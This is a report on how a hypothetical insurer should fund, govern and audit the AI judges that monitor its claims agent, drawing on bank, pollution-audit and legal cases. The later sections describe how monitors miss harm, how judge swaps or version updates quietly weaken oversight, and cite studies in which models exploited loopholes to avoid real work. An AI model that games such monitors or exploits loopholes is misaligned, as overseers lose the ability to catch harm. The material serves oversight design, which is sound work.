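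Yale based its carbon price on a US government estimate of the damage that a ton of carbon dioxide does to society. Each building paid for harm that fell almost entirely on others, so the charge resembled an expected-loss fee. Yale randomly assigned 20 buildings to four groups.

| Group | What happened to the money |
|---|---|
| No carbon price | The buildings paid nothing |
| Charge with money set aside | 20% of the revenue was for energy efficiency |
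| Charge with a fixed target | Buildings that cut emissions by at least 1% from past levels shared the revenue |
| Charge with a relative target | Buildings that cut emissions by more than the trial's average shared the revenue |

Energy use fell more in the buildings that faced a charge than in those that didn't, though the Electrochemical Society doesn't say how much more. Some managers turned down the heating by one degree Celsius or made sure people switched off lights. Others paid for motion sensors or more efficient bulbs. Esty told Yale Daily News that "when people have to pay for a harm, they work to reduce it".

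Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than most studies of internal charges, but the trial was short and small, with an average of five buildings per group. The researchers also credited greater awareness of energy use and competition between buildings. Regular reports might have achieved some of this without a charge.

In July 2017, Yale extended the charge to 259 buildings and returned the revenue based on how each building's energy use had changed relative to the university's as a whole. Energy use fell, but not by enough to show statistically that the charge was responsible, according to the Yale Daily News article *Carbon Charge program set to fund climate initiatives*. By then the price was $20 a ton, which may have weakened its effect. A modest effect would also have been harder to detect without a randomly chosen comparison group.

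Yale then stopped returning the money and put it into a central fund for large projects. The programme's director, Casey Pickett, explained that individual units were limited in what they could do with their buildings. The home division is similarly limited, since it can choose between judges but probably can't build a better one. The insurer could use some of the fees to pay the platform team to improve the judge for everyone.

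Yale could also meter the energy each building used, an advantage the insurer would lack. Even so, problems with tracking energy kept 227 of its 500 buildings out of the programme. The trial is good evidence that managers respond to a price on harm, but it gives little indication of what they would do if they could make the harm harder to measure.

Companies have published little about their own carbon charges. Barron, Parker and colleagues (2020) report in *Carbon Pricing Approaches for Climate Decisions in U.S. Higher Education* that more than 600 businesses used internal carbon prices, but only 37 had disclosed that the price had changed their decisions. Some organisations instead add a proxy price to a project's estimated cost without billing anyone, as Princeton University has done for construction since 2008. The insurer could likewise add expected losses to the cost of a proposed agent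 before approving it. This would be simpler than a monthly fee, but would give the division no reason to keep up its checks afterwards.

### How banks charge for operational risk

Banks have tried something closer to an expected-loss fee. Since Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, regulators have required them to hold capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) against operational risk. Operational risk is the risk of loss, including legal costs, from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. A mistake by an AI agent would fit this definition. Capital is expensive, so a bank that assigns more of it to a riskier business line gives that line's managers a reason to reduce the risk.

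Basel II offered three ways to calculate the amount. The simplest took 15% of the bank's average revenue over three years. A second applied a rate between 12% and 18% to the revenue of each of eight business lines. Neither depended on the quality of a line's controls. If the insurer used such a formula, its charge would work like a levy on revenue, and the home division could switch off its judge without paying more.

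Under the third method, large banks used their own statistical models. Rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) required these models to be able to divide capital among business lines in a way that encouraged those lines to manage risk better. According to *OpRisk North America*, a Union Bank executive told a conference that dividing capital by each unit's risks and losses was useful if a bank did it properly.

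In practice, the models had trouble with rare, large losses. *Bank capital for operational risk* calls them fragile because small changes in the data could greatly change the result. It also criticises US regulators for not reducing banks' capital requirements when they invested in better controls. A manager who pays for a better check and sees no change in the charge has little reason to pay for another.

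Sands and colleagues conclude that capital for operational risk has little or no influence on how banks manage it, and that managers see it "more as a tax than a controllable variable". Sands had inside experience as a former chief executive of the bank Standard Chartered, though he also still held shares in it. By contrast, banks do use capital charges to decide which loans to make, because they can estimate the risk of a loan fairly well and can reduce the charge by lending less.

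Delays also made the charges less useful. In the data Sands and colleagues used, the median loss became public six years after the conduct behind it began. A charge based on past losses can therefore penalise managers for something their predecessors did, perhaps with a product the bank no longer sells. In 2016, the Basel Committee, which sets these international standards, proposed replacing all three methods with a formula based on a bank's size and past losses. Sands and colleagues objected that the formula would still be backward-looking and would do little to encourage better controls.

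They proposed a reserve with three parts. The first would be a minimum based on the bank's size. The second would use statistics to cover losses frequent enough to model, such as card fraud. For the third, which would cover everything else, the regulator would judge the bank's risks and controls, raising the requirement if controls were weak and lowering it once the bank had fixed them.

The insurer could split its fee in the same way. It could base the charge for ordinary overpayments on audits, and have an independent risk team set the charge for rare disasters after examining the home division's checks. The division would probably dispute the second charge because it would rest on judgement, but that charge would fall when the checks improved.

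Even this may be the wrong tool for the worst accidents. Sands and colleagues point out that regulators of aviation and nuclear power tend not to use capital requirements and rely more on standards, reporting and inspection. The insurer could similarly require a check on every very large payment, even if the fee for leaving it unchecked is small.

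## Separating who pays from who decides

If head office requires a check on every very large payment, the home division no longer decides whether to check those payments, even if it pays for the checks. The payment schemes compared earlier mostly let the division choose its coverage, judge and threshold, and were meant to guide those choices by setting the right price. The insurer could instead bill the division and let someone else make those choices.

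This removes the main weakness of a usage charge. A division that can't reduce coverage can lower its bill only by reducing the number of actions, for example by stopping the agent from repeating policy lookups, which is what the insurer wants.

The strongest experiment on who should choose and pay a checker took place at factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and sends a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Originally, each plant chose its auditor and paid them directly.

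An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. Despite these safeguards, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

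Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for these changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and a small profit.
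- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took back-check readings at some of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

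Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke. The back-checks found 59% of plants over the limit. 73% of the auditors' particulate readings were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the back-check readings. The auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

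The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still put 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, where only 14% of back-checks fell. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new one. This suggests that the firms changed their behaviour, and that the result doesn't just reflect more honest firms joining the trial.

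About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants and falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were real.

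Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The regulator's penalties explain why. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would probably have brought a severe penalty. At the insurer, more honest alerts would likewise do little to make the home division's agent safer if head office ignored them.

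### How much the payment mattered

The trial introduced the reforms together, so it can't show what central payment would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they argue that the changes depend on each other. A plant that could still choose its auditor would look for a lenient one, even if a central fund paid the fee. Random assignment wouldn't help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. Without back-checks, auditors could keep a higher fee or share it with the plant.

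When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump at the other plants. But the bonus started for all the auditors in the new system at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed.

Gujarat's later policy is more informative about payment. In 2015 the state adopted random assignment, using software that gives auditors and officials no say in who audits a plant. According to J-PAL, the plants pay for these audits themselves, at a fixed price. They therefore can't choose their auditor or bargain over the fee. J-PAL doesn't report how accurate the audits have been since then, so the policy is evidence that the arrangement is practical, but not that it works as well as the trial did.

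India has since taken up the idea nationally. Rules issued by its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) require auditors to be assigned at random and let the central government set guidelines on the amount and payment of fees. But under the rules, an auditor's duties also include audits assigned by a project's owner, which seems to leave room for the old conflict of interest.

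The insurer differs from Gujarat in two important ways. Its platform team doesn't lose customers when its judge is strict, and its head office can dismiss a division's manager, a power the Pollution Control Board lacks over plant managers. The two cases become much more similar if the home division can choose its judge from several outside vendors. A vendor with a lenient judge could then offer a lower price and fewer interruptions, as a lenient auditor could in Gujarat.

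### Who should make each decision

A workable arrangement needs a risk team that is outside the division and reports to someone other than the division's head. The table shows how the insurer could divide the decisions. This proposal is based on the cases in earlier sections, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the home division does |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum coverage for each risk class | The risk team, with yearly approval from the board | Explains which actions can cause harm |
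| Checks stricter than the minimum | The home division | Decides, and pays the extra cost |
| A different judge or a higher threshold | The risk team, after tests by the platform team | May request a change |
| A time-limited exception | The chief risk officer | Gives a reason and an end date |
| More money as the number of actions grows | Automatic up to a limit, then the finance chief and chief risk officer together | Forecasts how much it will use the agent |

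A risk class is a group of actions that could do similar amounts of harm. Suppose the agent makes 50,000 payments a month, sends 10,000 letters refusing claims and takes 940,000 other actions, mostly lookups. The risk team could require the strong judge for every payment and refusal, and the cheap judge for a random 5% of the rest. The judges would cost about $6,500 a month, compared with $100,000 for using the strong judge on every action. The small sample could reveal that a supposedly harmless type of action had started to cause frequent problems.

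The minimum should specify recall as well as coverage. Otherwise the division could meet a requirement to check every payment by using a judge that catches almost nothing. The risk team also has to classify each action, because a division that classified its own actions could call a refusal letter "routine correspondence" and avoid the check.

Before anyone changes the judge, the platform team should run the old and new versions on the same known cases. A small test could easily miss a drop of a few points in recall. If a judge catches 80 of 100 harmful test cases, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Narrowing that margin to two points either way would take about 1,500 cases. Comparing both judges on the same cases usually takes fewer, since only the cases on which they disagree affect the measured difference.

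Exceptions should end automatically. Otherwise a temporary change can last for years, as happened with the rules TD Bank switched off. After a big storm, the insurer's chief risk officer might let the home division spend 14 days paying claims under $500 without waiting for a reviewer. The software would then restore the old setting unless the officer renewed the exception, and a second renewal could require the chief executive's approval. The platform team would keep the logs and run the strong judge on the unreviewed payments afterwards.

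### Fixed budgets and budgets tied to activity

The power to set minimum coverage is of little use without the money to meet it. Monitoring a million actions a month with the strong judge costs the insurer $156,000, made up of $15,000 for upkeep and 14.1 cents per action for everything else. The table compares a budget fixed at $156,000 a month with one that changes with the number of actions. It assumes that the platform team checks a random sample when it can't afford to check everything.

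| Actions a month | Coverage on a fixed $156,000 | Harmful actions missed | Budget tied to activity | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100% | 10 | $156,000 | 10 |
| 2 million | 49% | 61 | $297,000 | 20 |
| 4 million | 24% | 162 | $579,000 | 40 |

When the number of actions doubles, the fixed budget saves $141,000 a month compared with full coverage, but 41 more harmful actions get through, at a cost of $410,000. Checking the riskiest actions first would help only until the risky actions alone used up the budget.

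The number of actions is a better basis for the oversight budget than the agent's inference bill. A budget set at 20% of that bill would fall from $100,000 to $10,000 if inference became ten times cheaper. That would still pay for the strong judge's computing, but it would leave nothing toward the $30,000 for reviewers or the $15,000 for upkeep. Engineers could bundle fifty payments into one action, though, so the insurer should count each payment separately.

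With a fixed budget, the finance department knows what monitoring will cost, and the platform team has a reason to look for savings. If the team's budget instead grows with every action, the team gains from a wasteful agent. The finance department can limit that gain by reviewing the price per check every year, and a usage charge would discourage the home division from running unnecessary actions.

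The insurer also needs a rule for when spending passes the automatic limit, say 20% above the forecast. The finance chief and chief risk officer could then approve more money or slow the agent down. If they do neither, the agent should pause and claims handlers should take over urgent cases. U.S. Bank instead limited its monitoring to fit its staff, setting thresholds according to how many investigators it had. Pausing the agent also gives the home division a reason to forecast its activity honestly, since a low forecast would soon delay its own work.

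### What US prosecutors ask about resources

When a US company is under criminal investigation, federal prosecutors can use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) to judge how seriously the company tried to prevent wrongdoing. Their judgment can affect whether they bring charges, how large a penalty they seek and whether the company must accept an outside monitor.

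One of prosecutors' three main questions is whether the compliance programme has enough resources and power to work. They ask whether the company has ever refused its compliance staff's requests for resources, and why. They ask where those staff sit in the company, for example under a business function or in an independent department, and whether the staff can go directly to the board. They also look for an "imbalance" between the technology a company uses to find business opportunities and the technology it uses to detect risks.

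That last comparison matters for AI agents because a firm may spend heavily on the agent and very little on checks, but it doesn't imply a fixed ratio. Prosecutors may give a company credit for concentrating on high-risk transactions even if it fails to prevent an offence. The insurer could therefore defend spending $6,500 a month on judges for a $500,000 agent if it had good evidence that lookups were harmless. That spending would be much harder to defend if the risk team had asked for more and finance had refused without giving a reason. A written record of each refusal would help, and might also make managers more careful about refusing.

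The 2024 version also covers AI directly. Prosecutors ask whether a company has controls to monitor the AI it uses in its business and what "baseline of human decision-making" it uses to assess that AI. They also ask how it measures the accuracy, precision or recall of its data analytics models.

Forensic Risk Alliance, a consultancy, said in 2026 that the guidance still shaped assessments. A new department-wide enforcement policy that year also kept the expectation that companies have effective, risk-based compliance programmes, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

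None of this creates a general duty to fund AI monitoring. The U.S. Department of Justice calls its questions "neither a checklist nor a formula". The U.S. Sentencing Guidelines, which courts use to calculate criminal fines, come closer to a requirement. For a compliance programme to count as effective, the people who run it day to day must have "adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access" to the board or one of its committees. But a company that falls short mainly loses a chance at a lower fine. The guidelines also let the company choose which budget the resources come from.

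### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act does impose a legal duty, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a firm using such a system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor how the system works, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend the system if it has reason to think using it as instructed could create certain serious risks. An overseer who needed the home division's permission to pause an agent would probably lack the necessary authority.

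"Support" presumably includes enough time and money to do the job, but Article 26 doesn't specify how much. It also leaves the firm free "to organise its own resources and activities" when carrying out the oversight measures the system's provider recommends. An insurer could meet the duty with a central budget, a levy or a charge to the division, as long as the overseers had what they needed.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as education and employment, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amended text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*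 keeps the wording on competence, training, authority and support.

The duties might not cover the invented insurer's agent, because Annex III mentions insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, and this agent handles home claims. But IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that some uses, such as routing insurance claims, need closer analysis than a simple chatbot. The insurer should therefore at least record why it thinks its agent falls outside the list. The IAPP also warns that many firms treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight. A record of who can change a threshold or stop the agent would be more convincing.

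The American and European texts call for adequate resources or support but don't specify which budget must provide them. India's audit rules go further by giving the government a say in how auditors get paid, but they apply to environmental matters such as pollution.

### Slow decisions and local knowledge

Managers in the home division could reasonably object that a central risk team doesn't understand claims and will take weeks to answer. The managers know which repair firms send inflated bills and which customers often change bank accounts. A rule written without them could delay thousands of good payments and miss the bad ones.

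The division should therefore help write the rules. US prosecutors also ask whether a company consulted its business units before introducing new policies. The right to add stricter checks lets the division act on a new kind of fraud the same day.

Central staff can learn the business too. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor needs a long time to understand a client, as in financial auditing, assignments should probably last longer than a year. The insurer could assign a risk analyst to the home division for two or three years, then rotate the job. In a longer posting, the analyst would learn more about claims but would also have more time to become friendly with the managers whose requests they may have to refuse.

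The insurer can estimate the cost of delay. Suppose the division asks for a higher threshold that would save $18,000 a month in false alarms. If the change is harmless, a ten-day wait for review loses $6,000 of those savings. If the change would lower recall by ten percentage points, it would add $50,000 a month in losses, for a net cost of $32,000 a month, or $192,000 if the mistake lasted six months. The review is worth the wait if more than about 3% of requests would do that much damage, not counting the cost of the risk team's time.

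For low-risk actions, such a long wait is harder to justify. The risk team could approve a range of thresholds in advance and let the division choose any setting within it. For payments and refusals, the team could promise an answer within two working days and keep the old setting until then. If the team often missed its deadline, the insurer would need to hire more people or widen the approved range.

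A central team may also be too cautious. If top management blames it for every bad payment it misses but never for delaying a payment, it will want more checks than the insurer should buy, especially when the home division pays for them. The division should be able to appeal to an executive responsible for both losses and costs, and the risk team should have to estimate what each new requirement would prevent. The finance department could challenge those estimates or negotiate a lower price per check, but it shouldn't be able to reduce coverage on its own.

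## Checking whether monitoring has been eroded

Monitoring can weaken even when only the risk team is allowed to lower coverage or raise a threshold. The home division might launch a new type of action that never reaches the judge, or the judge's vendor might replace it with a newer version. An audit once or twice a year could find such changes. Bank regulation and recent tests of AI monitors suggest how to carry out each step of the audit, but no published study appears to have tested the whole procedure.

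### Counting every action

The auditor should first count the agent's actions using systems that don't depend on the monitoring software. At the insurer, the payment system records each payment, the mail system records each letter, and the model vendor's invoice shows how much text the agent processed. The auditor can then compare these totals with the number of actions the judge scored.

Suppose the payment system shows 52,500 payments by the agent last month, but the judge scored only 50,000. The other 2,500 are partial refunds, which the home division added in March without connecting them to the judge, so nothing has ever checked them. The monitoring dashboard still shows 100% coverage because it counts only the actions it receives, but the true figure for payments is about 95%.

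An accurate coverage figure can still leave out a lot. OpenAI's 99.9% figure, for example, covered internal coding traffic but not every training run.

The auditor should also confirm that the monitor reads the right data. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes an automated observer that looked for plausible but false output from a small AI system. For five days, the observer scanned three disabled jobs while its daily logs showed success. The same system had once run 67 checks for months on only empty text.

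### Listing a year of changes

Next, the auditor lists every change made in the past year to coverage, judges, thresholds, alert limits and log storage, with the person who approved it and the reason they gave. The insurer's list might look like this.

| Date | Change | Approved by | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 12 | The vendor updated the judge | Nobody | None |
| March 3 | The agent began to pay partial refunds without a check | Home division's product manager | Faster launch |
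| June 27 | The judge's threshold rose from 85 to 90 | Home division's operations manager | Too many false alarms |
| June 29 | The insurer began to delete logs after 3 months instead of 12 | IT department | Storage budget |
| September 20 | The division limited alerts to 5,000 a month | Claims manager | Reviewers' workload |

Managers may forget changes or leave them off the list, so the auditor should compare the software's settings at the start and end of the year and look for differences that nobody recorded. The vendor's update belongs on the list even though nobody at the insurer chose it.

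The New York Department of Financial Services sets a similar standard for how banks monitor transactions. Its *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* requires a bank to identify every source of relevant data, document its thresholds and the assumptions behind them, and test its monitoring before and after putting it in place. The bank must also have policies for controlling, reporting and auditing changes. Each year, its board or a senior officer must confirm to the regulator that the monitoring complies.

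### What a random sample can show

The home division might already send a random sample of actions to the strong judge. The chance that the sample reveals at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − s × q)^n

where s is the share of actions in the sample, q is the judge's recall and n is the number of harmful actions. The table uses the earlier figures of 50 harmful actions a month and a recall of 80%.

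| Share sampled | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 0.4 | 49.6 |
| 5% | 87% | 2 | 48 |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 8 | 42 |
| 100% | Almost certain | 40 | 10 |

A 5% sample will probably reveal that a problem exists, but the judge can't block harmful actions among the other 95%.

The sample can also show roughly how large the problem is, if the insurer collects enough data. At a 5% sampling rate, each harmful action found represents about 25 in the full traffic. One month of sampling could easily turn up between zero and five, so the estimate for that month could be anywhere from 0 to 125. A year of sampling would usually turn up between 15 and 34, which implies about 31 to 71 harmful actions a month.

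A period without a catch is hard to interpret when the sample is small. With a 1% sample, a quarter would pass without a catch about 30% of the time. With a 5% sample, that falls to about 0.2%, so a quarter without a catch would suggest either that the agent had improved or that the judge had stopped working. Wu's observer raised no alerts in the 12 days for which it had full authority and usable records. As decided in advance, Wu reported the observer's precision as undefined rather than perfect.

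### Planting harmful cases

These estimates depend on knowing the judge's recall, which the auditor can measure by planting harmful actions, such as a payment for water damage supported by photographs of a different house. The payment system has to recognise the planted cases so that it doesn't pay them, but the judge and the reviewers shouldn't be able to tell them from real ones.

Each planted case should go through the whole process, including human review. If the judge flags 80 of 100 cases and the reviewers wrongly approve 20 of those 80, the insurer has stopped only 60. A test of the judge alone would miss the reviewers' errors. It would also miss a fault like the one at the coffee brand, whose gate wasn't connected to its judge's scores.

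If the judge catches 80 of 100 planted cases, its true recall is probably between about 71% and 87%. This 95% range uses the Wilson method, which is slightly more accurate than the approximation used for the earlier range of 72% to 88%. If the judge catches all 300 cases in a larger set, its miss rate is probably below 1%, because a judge that missed 1% of such cases would have only about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05).

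The same calculation is much less reassuring for ordinary traffic. If the division reports that reviewers checked 300 random unflagged actions and found nothing wrong, the harmful share could still be as high as 1%, or 10,000 in a million actions. To show that it was below one in 20,000, the reviewers would have to check about 60,000 actions without finding a problem, which would cost $360,000.

The auditor should also plant harmless cases, because a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a paper on replacing a model in a working system, reports both kinds of error for several automatic scoring methods. One method had a true-positive rate of 90.5% (90% range, 82% to 97%) and a false-positive rate of 37.5% (90% range, 19% to 58%).

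### Making the planted cases realistic

A judge's results on planted cases may not apply to other kinds of harm. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 1,505 pairs of responses, one with misbehaviour and one without. Their miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. The models were generally better at spotting open breaches of safety rules or permissions than subtler problems, such as reasoning distorted by a misleading hint.

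Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to detect insecure code, which cut its miss rate on that task from 59% to zero. But its miss rate rose to 86% on coding tasks where a model had exploited a loophole instead of solving the problem. If the insurer's platform team tuned the judge on the planted cases, the judge could similarly pass the audit while getting worse at catching other harm. The auditor should keep the cases secret and replace some of them for each audit.

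Measured recall also depends on the mix of cases the auditor plants. Suppose the judge catches 57 of 60 obvious cases and 23 of 40 subtle ones, for a measured recall of 80%. If 80% of the harmful actions in real traffic are subtle, its true recall is about 65%. The auditor can reduce this problem by modeling the planted cases on past incidents and customer complaints, and by reporting recall separately for each type of harm.

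Past incidents aren't enough, because they include only harm that someone found. Wu's fixed rules caught all six errors of the kinds they were designed for and none of four new kinds. The audit should therefore also include some cases that the platform team has never seen, which claims handlers would be well placed to invent.

### Reviewing cases just below the threshold

Planted cases test the judge on harm the auditor has thought of. Below-threshold testing uses real actions that scored slightly too low to raise an alert, so it can reveal harm that nobody expected.

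Suppose 2,000 actions a month score between 85 and 90, the range that the June change removed from review. The auditor has reviewers examine a random 100 of them, at a cost of $600, and they find eight real problems. That suggests about 160 problems a month among all 2,000, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 300.

If the insurer restored the old threshold, it would have to review all 2,000 cases. At the rates on the earlier cost sheet, reviewing the 1,840 false alarms at $8 each and the 160 real problems at $6 each would cost about $15,700, or $98 for each problem found. The insurer should restore the threshold if missing a problem costs it more than $98 on average. A division that pays for all the reviews but bears only a fifth of the losses would want to restore it only if a miss cost the insurer more than $490. If the average cost of a miss is between $98 and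 $490, the higher threshold has eroded monitoring.

If the result is bad, the auditor should sample the next range of scores and continue until problems are too rare to justify the cost of review.

Managers may resist these tests because the results put pressure on them to spend more. According to FinCEN, U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering officer wrote in 2009 that a regulator could easily argue that such testing "should lead to an increase in the number of queries worked". The bank stopped its tests less than three years later.

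### Comparing alerts with reviewers' time

The number of alerts should depend on how risky the agent's actions are, and the number of reviewers should depend on the number of alerts. To check whether the insurer is instead setting the number of alerts to fit the number of reviewers, the auditor compares alerts with staff time over the year.

Reviewing 5,000 alerts a month at six minutes each takes 500 hours. Suppose the home division's reviewers have only those 500 hours, and the agent's actions grow from 1 million to 1.3 million a month. If 0.5% of actions still deserved an alert, there would be 6,500 alerts. If the total stayed at 5,000 instead, 1,500 alerts a month would be missing because of the limit on review time. If a tenth of those were real problems, as on the cost sheet, reviewers would never see 150 real problems a month.

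A growing number of alerts can also hide a shortage of reviewers. If the same staff closed 8,000 alerts in 500 hours, they would have had less than four minutes for each. Some reviewers may have become faster, so the auditor should check whether they still catch the planted cases.

Staffing changes are another test. If the threshold fell soon after the division hired a reviewer and rose soon after one left, the division was probably setting it based on how many reviewers it had.

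### When a cheaper judge is an efficient saving

If the division has switched to a cheaper judge, the auditor should run both judges on the same planted cases. Suppose the strong judge catches 240 of 300 and the cheaper one catches 222, with 30 caught only by the strong judge and 12 only by the cheaper one. If the judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. With only 100 cases, a similar split would be 10 to 4, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

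The cheaper judge's recall is therefore almost certainly lower, by about six percentage points, but that doesn't prove erosion. On the earlier figures, each point of recall is worth $5,000 a month to the insurer, so the drop costs about $30,000 a month, while the cheaper judge saves $90,000. Even if the drop were ten points, near the top of the plausible range, the switch would still be an efficient saving, provided false alarms didn't increase much. It would become erosion if recall fell by more than 18 points. The cheap judge in the earlier examples, with a recall of 40%, has a much larger drop than that.

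This test is still necessary even if the cheaper judge's verdicts match the old judge's on ordinary traffic. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 cases in which a cheaper kind of judge was confident but wrong. Three language models gave the same wrong answer at least 96% of the time. Some of these cases may be errors in the human labels, but the result suggests that two judges can agree almost perfectly and still make the same mistakes. The correct answers for the planted cases should therefore come from people who know what happened, not from the old judge.

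Even a free update can weaken monitoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three open models scored the same research proposals, whose flaws human reviewers had already identified. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific explanation for each, so an auditor who read only the explanations could have concluded that the model was working.

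Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 test calls before replacing a judge, and responding according to how the scores change. If the scores have shifted but the order of the cases hasn't, the firm can adjust its threshold. If the order has changed, the firm should score the cases again or keep the old judge. If the new judge can no longer tell good cases from bad ones, the firm shouldn't use it. A small test can still understate the change. In their comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two models' scores fell on opposite sides of the threshold in 12.5% of the test cases but 33% of a larger set. These results come mostly from research proposals, and a judge of insurance payments might behave differently.

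### Signs that cost was the reason

Two of the five changes on the insurer's list came in the last week of June, just before managers report their quarterly results. If the changes had fallen on random days, the chance of two or more landing in the last week of any quarter would be about 5%. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because firms often finish projects at the end of a quarter, and an auditor who looks for patterns after seeing the dates will usually find one. The auditor should decide which dates count as budget dates before opening the list.

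A more specific sign is a threshold that produces exactly as many alerts as the reviewers can handle. Another is a series of changes that all reduce checking, since a division honestly adjusting its thresholds would sometimes lower them. It's also suspicious if finance refused a request for more reviewers shortly before the threshold rose, if nobody measured recall before a change, or if a test ended soon after it gave a bad result.

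The recorded reason may be incomplete. In 2013, staff at U.S. Bank prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the limits on alerts as a weakness. FinCEN found that the chief compliance officer removed those references from a draft and added positive information. The same officer had earlier rebuked a new colleague for putting concerns about unmonitored money transfers in an email. An auditor should ask for drafts and rejected budget requests, and talk privately to the people who review alerts.

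A rule New York proposed in 2015 would have banned banks from weakening their monitoring because they lacked "the resources to review the number of alerts" (Gibson Dunn, 2015). The final rule dropped this ban. It instead requires banks to fund monitoring that meets the rule's standards and to document how they plan to fix any serious weakness they find. The version current to March 2024 takes the same approach (Justia).

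A ban based on motive would have been hard to enforce, because most changes can have more than one reason. It might also have blocked some sensible changes, such as removing a rule that wasted reviewers' time on false alarms. The insurer can reverse a harmful change without proving a motive, but the motive affects what it should do next. If the division forgot to connect partial refunds to the judge, the insurer needs a better launch procedure. If it left them out to avoid the charge, the insurer should also reconsider how it bills for monitoring.

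### Who pays for the tests and acts on the results

Head office should pay for the audit from a budget that neither the home division nor the platform team controls. With control of the budget, the division would have a reason to cut tests that can only raise its costs, and the platform team would be testing its own judge. The budget should also cover the reviewers' time, or the tests will leave them less time for real alerts.

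These checks need not cost much. Suppose the insurer writes 300 new planted cases a year at $30 each, reviews 100 cases below the threshold every month at $6 each, and spends $20,000 a year on an auditor's time. The total is $36,200 a year, about 2% of the $1.87 million it spends monitoring the agent with the strong judge.

An internal audit department could do this work, and an outside firm could repeat part of it every few years. Some AI developers have already let outsiders examine their monitoring. In a pilot that began in February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave a research organisation non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

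The insurer should decide what counts as a bad result before anyone runs the test, because managers can otherwise find reasons to excuse one. For a judge that is supposed to have 80% recall, the insurer could set the minimum at 225 catches out of 300 planted cases. A judge that still had 80% recall would miss that minimum only about 1% of the time, while one that had dropped to 70% would miss it about 97% of the time.

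If the judge fails, the platform team should restore the previous judge or threshold while the risk team investigates. The audit report should include a date for the next test and go to both the division and the board's risk committee. Head office also needs money in reserve for extra reviewers, or the power to slow the agent down until head office can hire them. Without either, managers might limit monitoring to what the existing staff can handle, as U.S. Bank's chief compliance officer chose to do. Head office shouldn't fine the division for problems the division reports itself, since that would discourage it from looking for them.

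The insurer also has to find the harm that monitoring has already missed. If it had used a bad judge for six months, running the strong judge on all 300,000 payments from that period would cost about $30,000. But the insurer now deletes logs after three months, so it could recheck only about half of the payments.
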